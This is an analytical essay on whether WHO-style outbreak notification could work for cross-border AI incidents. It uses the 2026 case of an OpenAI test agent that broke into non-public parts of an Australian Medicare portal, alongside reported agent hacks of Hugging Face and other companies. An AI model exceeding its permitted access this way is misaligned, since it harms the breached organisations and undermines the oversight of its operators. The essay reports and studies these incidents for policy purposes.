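# Where the outbreak notification analogy fails for AI incidents

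## How does outbreak notification work, and why has it been proposed for AI?

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the rules under which governments warn the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, of disease outbreaks and other health events that may cross borders. They bind 196 countries, and Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, count them among the most widely adopted treaties. Since late 2025, several authors have suggested that governments need a similar agreed way to warn one another when an artificial intelligence (AI) system has caused serious harm in more than one country, or looks likely to.

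The proposal rests on an analogy between outbreaks and AI incidents, but the two differ in several ways. AI incidents tend to begin inside companies. The facts may be too sensitive to share, and someone may have caused the incident on purpose. Software can spread faster than any virus, and AI incidents have no equivalent of a case count. Whether any of these differences defeats the proposal depends on how outbreak notification works in practice.

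That system used to be much narrower. Its predecessor, which WHO's member states adopted in 1951, covered six diseases: plague, cholera, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. Later revisions cut the list to three. Member states called for broader rules in 1995 but did not adopt them until 2005, after SARS, a new respiratory disease, had spread internationally in 2002 and 2003. SARS was not on the list, so the old rules did not require states to report it. Phelan and Gostin describe the 2005 revision as replacing the fixed list with a focus on health hazards of every kind.

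### One outbreak, step by step

Suppose that over ten days a district hospital admits a dozen people with severe pneumonia, and no test identifies the cause. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a circular letter containing the amended text, sets out what should happen next. Article 5 obliges every state to maintain the capacity to detect, assess and report such events, and Annex 1 specifies what is required at each level. Local health workers must be able to notice illness or death above the normal level for the time and place. They immediately report the essential details, which are symptoms, laboratory results, the number of cases and deaths, and any measures taken. A regional office confirms the report and, if it looks urgent, sends it to national officials, who have 48 hours to assess it.

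To decide, officials use a decision instrument, Annex 2. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*, they consider whether the event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread to other countries, and whether it could well lead other countries to restrict trade or travel. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. A dozen unexplained pneumonias are plainly unusual and probably serious, so this state has to notify WHO even though nobody yet knows what the disease is.

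Officials must notify WHO of even a single case of four diseases, without working through the four questions: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and influenza caused by a subtype new to humans. For a longer list of diseases, including cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always work through the questions but may conclude that no notification is due.

Under Article 6, the state has 24 hours from the end of its assessment to notify WHO through its National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Together, the two deadlines mean that at most three days should pass between an urgent report reaching the capital and a warning reaching WHO. The earlier steps have no fixed limit. Annex 1 says only "immediately", so a slow hospital can cause a long delay before the first deadline begins to run. The first notification can contain little detail.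 The state then keeps sending what it learns, including, where possible, case definitions (the agreed criteria for deciding whether a patient counts as a case), laboratory results, the source of the risk, counts of cases and deaths, and the conditions that affect the spread. If officials know too little to answer the four questions, Article 8 says they should consult WHO anyway.

The government may keep quiet because it fears the trade and travel restrictions in the fourth question. Article 9 lets WHO take account of reports from other sources, such as a newspaper, a worried doctor or a foreign ministry. Before acting on such a report, WHO must ask the state concerned to verify it, that is, to confirm or deny it. Under Article 10, the state has 24 hours to reply and provide whatever public health information it has. Other governments are a further check. If one of the pneumonia patients flies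 abroad and falls ill there, the country of arrival should tell WHO within 24 hours of getting the evidence, as far as practicable. The same applies to infected insects and contaminated goods. If the first state turns down WHO's offer to help assess the outbreak, WHO should share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies it.

Article 11 limits what WHO may do with a notification in the meantime. WHO uses it to verify and assess the event and to help the state, and does not make it generally available to other governments until one of several conditions holds. The main conditions are that WHO has declared an emergency or confirmed international spread, that control measures are unlikely to work or the state lacks the means to carry them out, or that the movement of people and goods calls for immediate international measures. WHO must also consult the state before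 releasing anything. This looks like a bargain in which a government that reports early gets some protection from the consequences of reporting.

In the last step, WHO's Director-General decides under Article 12 whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". This is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General weighs the state's information, the Annex 2 questions, the scientific evidence and the advice of a committee of experts. The state where the outbreak is happening can give its view but cannot veto the decision. If it and the Director-General still disagree after 48 hours, the matter goes through the expert committee's procedure and a decision follows. A declaration leads to non-binding temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and trade,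 which lapse after three months unless WHO extends them.

In 2024, WHO's members adopted amendments that left the steps above mostly unchanged. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", a financing mechanism, a committee to encourage compliance, and equity and solidarity as guiding principles. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the amended text has been current since 19 September 2025 and applies to 182 of the 196 parties. WHO's letter set a later date, 19 September 2026, for four states that had rejected an earlier round of amendments, unless they rejected this one too.

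### What counts as an AI incident, and as an AI emergency

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. However, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds no settled one. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets policy standards, requires actual harm for an "incident" and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, the largest public collection, accepts alleged harms and near-harms. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" category covers deaths, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, has its own category and threshold.

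The definition matters because reporting duties and alarm thresholds won't cover anything it leaves out. The broad version, which includes near misses, seems to suit a warning system better, because a warning that has to wait for harm comes late. The health rules also cover any occurrence that "creates a potential for disease".

An AI emergency is a confirmed or suspected AI incident that threatens severe harm across borders and needs a response from more than one state. The idea draws heavily on Jon Truby's essay *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* (TIME, December 2025). Like WHO's definition of an international health emergency, Truby's definition requires an "extraordinary event" that poses a cross-border risk. It is somewhat stricter than WHO's because the event must also exceed any single country's capacity to cope.

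Truby also proposed including suspected cases. This is practical because the first signs of an AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure, and it might take a long time to establish that an AI system was involved, if that could be established at all. If the rule required proof, governments would be idle during the hours that matter most. Health officials face the same problem with the unexplained pneumonia, and Annex 2 deals with it by leaving the cause out of its questions.

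The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, uses "emergency" a little differently. On its three-step scale, as described by Gomez and colleagues, an incident is contained and recoverable, an emergency moves faster and needs urgent national or perhaps international intervention, and a crisis causes large-scale harm, often across borders or sectors. An emergency in this sense can stay inside one country.

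### Who wants to borrow the health model, and which parts

The Future Society counts three jurisdictions that already impose duties to report AI incidents (California, New York and the EU), but objects that "reporting is not response". A company's report to a regulator in California or the EU does not by itself warn anyone in Kenya. It is also unclear when other countries should be warned. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. The health rules contain the two pieces that seem to be missing for AI: a test for when a local event concerns other countries, and a body responsible for declaring that it does.

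Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, wants to borrow the most. The essay proposes that an international body be able to declare an emergency and coordinate the response, as under the IHR, and adds elements of agreements on nuclear accidents, emergency telecommunications and cybercrime. The resulting playbook has common triggers, a simple severity scale, a global coordinator who can convene people quickly, compatible reporting systems, backup communication by authenticated analogue means such as radio, and a list of containment measures that might include slowing down high-risk AI services. Every country would name a contact point available day and night, similar to the Focal Point that each party to the IHR has. Truby places the plan within the United Nations and says it needs no new agency, only advance agreement on how to use governments'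 existing legal tools. The Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises a second essay in TIME, which extends the plan to an AI system that escapes human control, again with warning signs and crisis triggers agreed beforehand.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, is much warier. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible at present and may become possible only after a crisis, so they ask what governments should have ready when one comes. They treat COVID-19, one of their three case studies, as the failure to avoid repeating. After WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, governments responded in very different ways, from Sweden's largely voluntary measures to China's mandatory quarantines. The official death toll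 is more than 7 million. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the failure to WHO's lack of enforcement powers, disputes over where the virus came from, and a search for someone to blame.

They still borrow parts of the outbreak system. They want cross-border teams of technical experts like the medical teams that WHO convenes during outbreaks, and they suggest housing these teams in the existing network of government AI safety institutes, probably starting among allies. They cite WHO as a model for sharing information about incidents. They also want emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance, though these would be domestic powers overseen by courts and legislatures.

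The third proposal comes from Gomez and colleagues at Arcadia Impact, which runs a taskforce on AI governance, and The Future Society. It is the closest in spirit to Annex 2. They reviewed the IHR, the emergency rules of several other fields, and AI laws in the EU and California, then derived eight criteria and arranged them as a flowchart. The flowchart classifies an incident as an escalation, which mobilises an international response; an alert, which offers information or support; or no action. They then tested it on ten documented incidents and invented variants to see where the criteria would miss something.

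*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a shorter account by Gomez and Machado, sets out the order of the questions most clearly. Officials first check that AI was a causal factor and that the incident is in scope, which excludes military uses. They then escalate a few kinds of event immediately, without waiting for confirmed harm. One example is the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Annex 2 treats smallpox in much the same way. For everything else, officials ask whether the incident belongs to a wider pattern, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, whether containing it takes more than one country, and whether any of the harm is irreversible and has effects abroad. A near miss leads to an alert if it exposes a weakness that other developers may share.

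None of these proposals copies the Regulations whole. Truby wants the declaration and the coordinator, Chatham House wants the expert teams and the habit of sharing, and Gomez and colleagues want the decision instrument. An objection to one part of the health system, such as the slowness of an emergency committee, may therefore not apply to a proposal that borrows a different part.

### What the health model takes for granted

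The IHR procedure relies on facts about disease that its drafters seldom had to state. Five of them seem unlikely to hold for AI.

Outbreak notification assumes, among other things, that a state can see what happens on its own territory. The duty to notify covers events within a state's borders, and Annex 1 presupposes a chain of clinics, laboratories and health offices that carries reports of illness from the village to the capital. Even in health, such a chain is partly an aspiration, since the Regulations gave states five years to build the capacity and allowed extensions after that. With AI the chain may not exist, and a government cannot report incidents it doesn't know about. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail.

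The model also depends on the facts being safe to share. Symptoms, case counts and the name of the affected district rarely help anyone start another outbreak. Article 11's confidentiality rules seem meant mainly to spare the reporting state needless damage to its trade and travel. They are also loose, since WHO sends information "in confidence" to all the parties, nearly two hundred governments, when other countries need it to respond to a risk. But a description of how an attacker got an AI system to break into a power company's network could help someone repeat the attack.

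Most outbreaks have no culprit. The Regulations apply whatever the origin of a disease, including deliberate release, but no step from notification to declaration requires anyone to identify who caused the outbreak, and the definition of a "health measure" expressly excludes law enforcement and security measures. The working assumption is that the state reporting an event and those receiving the report share the goal of containing the disease.

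National officials get 48 hours to assess an event and 24 to notify, a state asked for verification gets 24 to answer, and a disagreement over whether to declare an emergency can take another 48. These deadlines are quick for diplomacy, and they suit a threat that travels with people and goods and takes time to make anyone ill. Truby wants countries and companies to exchange essential information "in minutes, not days", which implies that the health timetable would be too slow for AI incidents.

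Finally, outbreak notification depends on counting cases. Local detection under Annex 1 means noticing more illness than expected, which requires a case definition, a tally and some idea of the normal level. Follow-up reports to WHO consist in large part of numbers. Public databases of AI incidents also contain numbers, but Abraham, Chen and colleagues argue in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that these cannot measure risk on their own, because they combine the true rate of harm with how widely people use a system, how late reports arrive and how much interest the press takes. Abraham and colleagues also borrow from public health, but they use the epidemiologist's method of following an outbreak through its phases, not the law of notification.

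### When does a difference matter?

A list of differences cannot by itself refute an analogy, because any two things differ in countless ways. The IHR, for example, has rules for killing rats on ships. AI has no equivalent, but nobody would count that against an alerting system for AI. Judging the analogy therefore requires some principle for separating the features that matter, such as case counts, from those that don't, such as rat control.

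Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), distinguished horizontal relations, which are similarities between two domains, from vertical relations, which are the connections within one domain that make one feature produce another. An argument from analogy assumes that a vertical relation in the first domain also holds in the second. A difference between the domains therefore seriously weakens the argument if it removes something the vertical relation needs, and otherwise weakens it little, however striking the difference looks. Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), similarly asks anyone arguing from analogy to state exactly how the features of the familiar case lead to the result, then check whether the new case lacks anything essential to that connection.

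Hesse and Bartha were mainly concerned with inference in science and mathematics, whereas outbreak notification for AI is a proposal for an institution. An astronomer who reasons from Earth to life on Mars cannot supply the water if it turns out to be missing, but people who draft a treaty can often make up for a missing feature by putting a duty on someone else or using another source of information. A difference between outbreaks and AI incidents therefore weakens the case for borrowing the regime only if some function of the regime (noticing an event, notifying, verifying, sharing, declaring) depends on the missing feature and nothing else can replace it.

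Outbreak notification depends on a risk to other countries, and contagion is only one way for that risk to arise. The events that the Government of Canada lists as reportable include contaminated food, chemical agents and radiological accidents, none of which pass from person to person as influenza does. An AI failure, like a chemical spill, can therefore warrant notification without being contagious. Notification also depends on governments being willing to speak openly, and sometimes they are not. Articles 9 and 10 partly make up for this through unofficial reports, reports from other states and the duty to answer WHO's questions. WHO can ask and can tell others what it knows, but it cannot make a government answer truthfully.

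An AI regime also has to be compared with the health system as it performs, not as the articles describe it. COVID-19 showed that WHO could issue a warning but could not make governments act together on it. If an AI regime had the same weakness, that would be a reason to expect less of both systems, not evidence that AI is a special case.

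## Who should raise the alarm when an incident begins inside a company?

For disease, the IHR make the state where the event happens responsible for raising the alarm. People fall ill in a particular place, and the government of that place usually has access to the patients and samples, and the legal power to make doctors hand over their records. No other government could send an inspector into the district hospital. Almost every outbreak is also some government's responsibility to report, because the parties to the IHR govern nearly all of the inhabited world.

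An AI incident can leave the harm, the evidence and the power to demand that evidence in different countries. Suppose a company in one country tests a model on computers in a second country, and the model breaks into a server in a third. The third country is the affected state because it suffers the harm. The best evidence of what happened is in the company's logs, which record what staff asked the model to do and what it then did. The power to demand those logs lies mainly with the company's home state, the country that regulates it. If the duty to notify depended on where the incident happened, it would probably fall on the affected state, because the break-in happened there, but that state may not know about it. The duty might also fall on the country that hosts the computers, whose government has even less reason to be watching.

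### The Medicare portal breach

Something like this happened in June 2026, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) relays the company's account. The model was working as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. It was supposed to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figure, it got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where the agency Services Australia publishes statistics on the national health insurance system. It read internal files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI had not authorised any of this, and found no evidence that the model had reached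 anyone's medical records. Its review also found activity involving three other Australian public bodies, one federal and two state.

This was a fairly minor security breach, nowhere near an AI emergency. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and compared the portal's defences to a fence that was not very high. But the breach's timeline is unusually easy to establish, because in November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which goes through those documents, and from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) in New York. They are in Australian time, so the breach is dated 19 June, although it was still 18 June in the United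 States.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email during a daily check | 35.5 hours |
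| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and tell the national cyber security centre | 4 days |
| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office and the cyber security coordinator | 4 days |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces the breach | 5 days |

The whole sequence took 97 days. OpenAI accounts for the first 83 and the Australian government for the last 14. (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives 84 days for OpenAI's part, but that figure takes its first date from American time and its last from Australian time.)

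For up to 54 of those 97 days, OpenAI did not know about the breach. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson gave this as the reason for the delay. The company found the breach only because it reviewed old training and test runs after its agents hacked Hugging Face, another technology company, in July. None of the deadlines in the IHR would have applied to this period, so a notification deadline alone would not have shortened it. The Regulations leave this period to the duty of surveillance in Annex 1. The equivalent for an AI company would be a duty to monitor its models while they run, keep the logs and have a person or another model read them.

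The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew about the incident. Under the IHR timetable, which allows 48 hours to assess a report and 24 more to notify, OpenAI would have sent a warning by 15 August. It took nearly ten times as long, and its account was still incomplete. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had obtained credentials, but the statement that Gibson relays, from the end of the month, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. Since the first notice needed correcting anyway, OpenAI could have sent it in August.

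OpenAI's email to Australia went to an address for security tip-offs from the public, rather than to anything like an IHR Focal Point. Staff checked the address once a day, and the email went unread for 35 and a half hours. They found it on a Friday afternoon, began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, so assessment took about four days, against the 48 hours in the health rules. The Australian Signals Directorate, which runs the national cyber security centre, learned of it the same day. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email was sent.

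Services Australia also seems to have been slow to ask questions. OpenAI's email offered a briefing, but the agency first contacted the company for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny, which relays Guardian reporting. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI that day. So for some of the 14 days, Australia was waiting for facts it could have requested. The same criticism doesn't apply to the last five days, because the IHR set no deadline for telling the public and officials had good reason to secure the portal first.

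A contact point staffed day and night might have saved Australia a week, but it could not have shortened the 83 days before the email.

### What OpenAI and Australia did next

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again on 6 October at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and explained the 29-day delay. According to testimony quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to the organisations concerned, and has since learned that it is better to inform them while it has only partial information. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) adds that OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, send them regular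 updates and review its agents' tests as far back as November 2025.

The explanation is believable. It describes an ordinary mistake, which the health rules are meant to prevent by calling for a first notice before anyone knows the cause. But the explanation may be incomplete. When Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, earlier in September, the company's security team had known about the breach for weeks. Marles said that Altman did not mention it, though Altman may not have known.

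More importantly, Kwon agreed at the same hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. Services Australia later reported that the agent had written files to an internal server, which nobody had found in 83 days. Australian officials also could not search the records that eventually revealed the breach. OpenAI said that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its own models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and that it had informed more than 100 organisations around the world. If governments had been responsible for reporting incidents in their own territory, each of those organisations' governments would have had to report something that only OpenAI was in a position to see.

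Australia first responded with a taskforce and a review, which was to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI had committed an offence. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third, which asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and notes that the review also raised a possible new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. Accepting the third recommendation commits the government only to considering a reporting duty. The recommendations contain no reporting rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Legislation should follow in 2027, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes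 plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

An Australian law of this sort would solve the problem by having the affected state impose a duty on a foreign company. It could work quite well for Australia, because OpenAI and its competitors want customers and data centres there and have something to lose. A small country with little to offer them would have much less leverage. And if every country with an affected organisation wrote its own law, a company in OpenAI's position could face dozens of duties from a single review of its logs, with different deadlines, forms and definitions.

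### Who has to report to whom

Existing reporting duties mostly require companies to report to a government that regulates them. Fischer and Presta (2026) survey these duties in *AI Goes Off Script*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank. They find that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI system has broken out of a test and into someone else's computers. The duties they do find come from the European Union and three US states.

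| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | The same | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In use, voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
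| New York, RAISE Act | State authorities | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | State authorities | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

Developers of general-purpose models can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI has done so. The Code sets specific deadlines for the Act's vague requirement to report "without undue delay". Once a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to send a first report if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California's 24-hour reports go to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police, instead of the emergency office.

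It is doubtful that the Medicare breach met any of these laws' definitions of a reportable incident, and Fischer and Presta think no breakout so far has clearly met the American ones. If the breach had been reportable and OpenAI's reporting period had started on 12 August, the 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois would have required a report by 15 August, the same day as the IHR's combined deadlines. The Code's rule for cybersecurity breaches would have required one by 17 August, and California's ordinary rule by 27 August, two weeks before the email. The American deadlines are therefore not absurdly slow by the standards of health law, and the newer ones match those standards.

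The recipients are a bigger problem, because none of those reports would have gone to Australia. SB 53 allows California's officials to pass the reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign governments. The wording of the 24-hour rule might cover a foreign authority, but only when someone's life or safety is in immediate danger. Article 55 of the AI Act names the AI Office and national authorities within the EU. Fischer and Presta's account of the New York and Illinois laws includes no duty to warn a foreign government either. A Californian emergency official who read about the Medicare portal on 27 August might well have telephoned Canberra, but no rule would have required it.

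The AI Act does contain a better rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 73 requires the provider, wherever it is based, to report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. This way of notifying the affected state works because the EU can bind all of its members and everyone who sells to them. No comparable arrangement exists between the United States and Australia.

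The EU also has something like WHO's power to ask for verification, and incident reports would be less useful to a regulator that couldn't request missing information. When OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, the Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Reporting an outbreak can harm the country that reports it. On 24 November 2021 South Africa told WHO about a new coronavirus variant that its scientists had identified by genetic sequencing. WHO named it Omicron two days later. Within a day of the report, Britain had announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries, and the EU, the United States and many others followed with restrictions. Dutch officials then found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so the variant had been in Europe before South Africa reported it. South Africa's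 foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for being good at sequencing. Britain lifted its ban in mid-December and the United States lifted its own at the end of the month.

Article 43 of the IHR is meant to protect a government in South Africa's position. Under it, travel restrictions should rest on scientific evidence and be no more restrictive than the reasonable alternatives. But WHO can only ask a country to reconsider a ban, not overrule it, and this may discourage the next government that finds a worrying variant from reporting it.

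A company deciding whether to report an incident worries about liability, reputation and competition rather than flight bans, and the Medicare case involved all three. Fischer and Presta explain that under the main American computer crime law, prosecutors must prove that someone intended the unauthorised access, which is difficult when a model acted on its own. Liability is therefore weak at home but uncertain abroad, and a company that writes to a foreign government may be giving it the first evidence for a criminal inquiry. A cautious lawyer would probably advise waiting until the facts were complete. That advice would have led to the same 29-day delay, though there is no evidence that this is why OpenAI waited.

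The evidence on reputation is mixed. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly scolded OpenAI, and the company faced a parliamentary hearing, over a breach that exposed no patient's records. However, much of the anger was about the delay and the public inbox. When asked which of the two was unacceptable, Albanese answered, "It was both." A telephone call in mid-August would presumably have harmed OpenAI's reputation less, though an AI agent breaking into a government health website would have been news whenever it came out.

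Competitors can use a company's admission of a breach against it. At the Sydney hearing Dave Orr, the head of safeguards at Anthropic, said that Anthropic had found no such breach in Australia and would have reported one "within a matter of days or sooner". Both companies told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. This is in their interests, because an admission does less damage if every rival has to make the same kind. Their support is also easy to give while the parliament has not yet drafted the law.

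States and companies differ most in how likely they are to get caught hiding an incident. South Africa could not have hidden Omicron for long, because laboratories in other countries were already detecting cases. OpenAI could probably have kept the Medicare breach secret forever. It deserves some credit for reporting the breach at all, since it had no clear legal duty to. Google's record is less encouraging. Fischer and Presta report that its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. (Google may have told the three companies sooner.) The newspaper played the role that unofficial sources have under Article 9 of the IHR, but it could do so only because somebody outside Google knew about the hacks.

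South Africa's complaint that it was punished for its sequencing applies to companies as well. Deadlines in California and in the Code of Practice run from discovery, so a company that never reads its old logs never has to report the incidents in them. OpenAI read its logs and faced a scandal in September, which a rival that left its own logs unread would have avoided. This is another reason to pair any duty to notify with a duty to monitor, and it also matters for how Australia writes its penalties. If the heaviest penalty is for the breach itself, a company that has found one has more reason to hide it. Penalties for late notice and for failing to look would give companies more reason to find breaches and report them promptly.

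### Are AI companies like hospitals?

A defender of the health model can reply that it already covers private institutions. A private hospital or commercial laboratory has no duty to report to WHO, but national law requires it to report certain diseases to health officials, who notify WHO. AI companies could report the same way. The United States, for example, could pass a law requiring OpenAI to report serious incidents to a federal office, which would assess them and warn other governments through an agreed international body.

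This reply is right that private control of the evidence does not make notification impossible, and that what was missing in the Medicare case was a national law. Notifying through the home state can be slow, but it would have been much faster than what happened. If a federal law had given OpenAI 72 hours from 12 August, and the federal office had then used all of the 72 hours in the IHR, a warning would have left Washington by 18 August, 23 days before the email reached the inbox in Australia.

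But the comparison with hospitals is too generous to the companies. A hospital that reports a dozen cases of pneumonia admits no fault, because it did not make the patients ill, whereas OpenAI was reporting its own model's conduct. A closer comparison would be a laboratory that has let a virus escape, or a food manufacturer that finds bacteria in its own product, and few people would rely on either to come forward without inspections and penalties. Outbreaks also seldom reach only one hospital, so if one hides its cases, health officials can still spot the outbreak from patients at others. The Medicare case had no equivalent of those other hospitals.

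The company's home government is also a less reliable source of warnings than it appears. A health ministry that hears about pneumonia in one of its own districts has its own citizens to protect, and often wants WHO's help. An American office that heard about the Medicare portal would have learned of harm to Australians, caused by a company that many American officials regard as a national asset. Passing the warning on would have invited a foreign government to investigate that company. Close allies such as the United States and Australia might routinely warn each other anyway, but the United States and China seem less likely to do so promptly. Health law does ask governments for something similar when a sick traveller arrives from another country, but in that case the reporting government has to deal with the patient and wants to know where the disease came from.

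### Reporting straight to an international body

Companies could report incidents directly to an international body, which would then warn the affected states, so that officials in a reluctant home state could not hold up the report. The company would have to contact only one organisation, and the body would know whom to call in each affected state at any hour, provided that governments had named the contact points that Truby proposes. The body would also see all of a company's reports together. When OpenAI emailed the affected organisations, each learned about its own breach but could not tell from the email how many others there were.

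The main objection to having companies report directly to an international body is that the body would struggle to enforce the duty. Treaties bind states, and an international body generally has no power to fine a company or seize its logs. Even governments find it hard to set penalties that matter to companies of this size. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI was spending every two days on reviewing its logs. Direct reporting would therefore depend on the company's goodwill unless its home state wrote the duty into law. Governments would also be reluctant to let a company describe a weakness in someone's computers to international officials before their own security services had seen the description. Someone would have to sort the reports too, most of which would concern incidents no larger than the Medicare breach.

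Shipping law combines the two routes. Under MARPOL, the international treaty on pollution from ships, the captain of a ship that spills oil must report it without delay to the nearest coastal state. The captain is a private person, and the country where the ship is registered makes the duty binding through its own law. But the captain reports directly to the coastal state, without waiting for the country of registration to approve the message. For AI, the equivalent rule would require the company to warn both the organisation its model has harmed and the contact point of the affected state, with copies to its own government and the international body. The home state would punish companies that failed to do so.

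An international AI body could treat its copy as WHO treats an unofficial report under Article 9 of the IHR, and give the home state 24 hours to confirm or deny it. To stay silent, the home state would then have to leave a direct question unanswered, about an incident that the affected state already knew of.

All of this depends on the few countries where the major AI developers are based being willing to legislate. The health system needs nearly every country to take part, because an outbreak can start anywhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia are all American, so one US federal law could cover all six. There is no such law yet, and Australia's own laws can only partly fill the gap. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to cover because the developer has no logs of what other people's copies do. If a stranger had used such a model to get into the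 Medicare portal in June, no company could have sent an email about it, and Services Australia would have had to notice the break-in by itself.

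## Can AI incidents be counted the way cases of disease are?

Even if AI companies reported every serious incident within 72 hours, whoever received the reports would still have to interpret them as a whole. Health officials do this largely by counting cases, but AI incidents are hard to count in any useful way.

### What a count does in an outbreak

In the example of the district hospital with a dozen unexplained pneumonias, investigators need a case definition before they can count cases. It might be "anyone admitted in the district since 1 March with a fever and pneumonia on a chest X-ray, in whom tests for the usual causes came back negative". This is crude, but two doctors working separately will mostly agree on who fits it. Once a laboratory has identified the microbe and developed a test, investigators can tighten the definition and separate confirmed cases from suspected ones. One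 case is then much like another, so officials can compare twelve cases in the district with thirty in a distant city.

Comparing case counts between places also requires a denominator, the number of people who could have fallen ill. Twelve cases in a district of 20,000 people is a rate of 60 per 100,000, whereas thirty cases in a city of a million is a rate of 3 per 100,000. The disease is far more common in the district, even though the city has more cases.

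Counts from successive weeks give a growth rate. If there are 12 new cases in the first week, 24 in the second and 48 in the third, the outbreak doubles every seven days, and its growth rate r is ln 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.1 per day. If patients typically infect others five days after catching the disease, the reproduction number R (the average number of people each patient infects) is roughly e^(5r), or 1.6. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

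An incomplete count of cases still gives the right growth rate, as long as doctors find the same share of cases each week. If they find one case in ten and report 12, 24 and 48 cases over three weeks, the true numbers are 120, 240 and 480, which also double every week.

The numbers used in outbreak alerting depend on the decision being made. A hospital watching for unusual illness compares this week's count with those of past weeks. Officials using Annex 2 to judge how serious an event is consider whether the number of cases or deaths is large for the place, time and population, so they are judging a rate. Growth rates and R matter more later, when WHO decides whether to declare an emergency, whether control measures are working and when the emergency is over.

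### What the databases count

By mid-November 2026, the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1828, while the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,011 incidents and hazards. The two differ partly because they define what to count differently, which is what two health agencies would suspect if their totals for the same disease differed tenfold.

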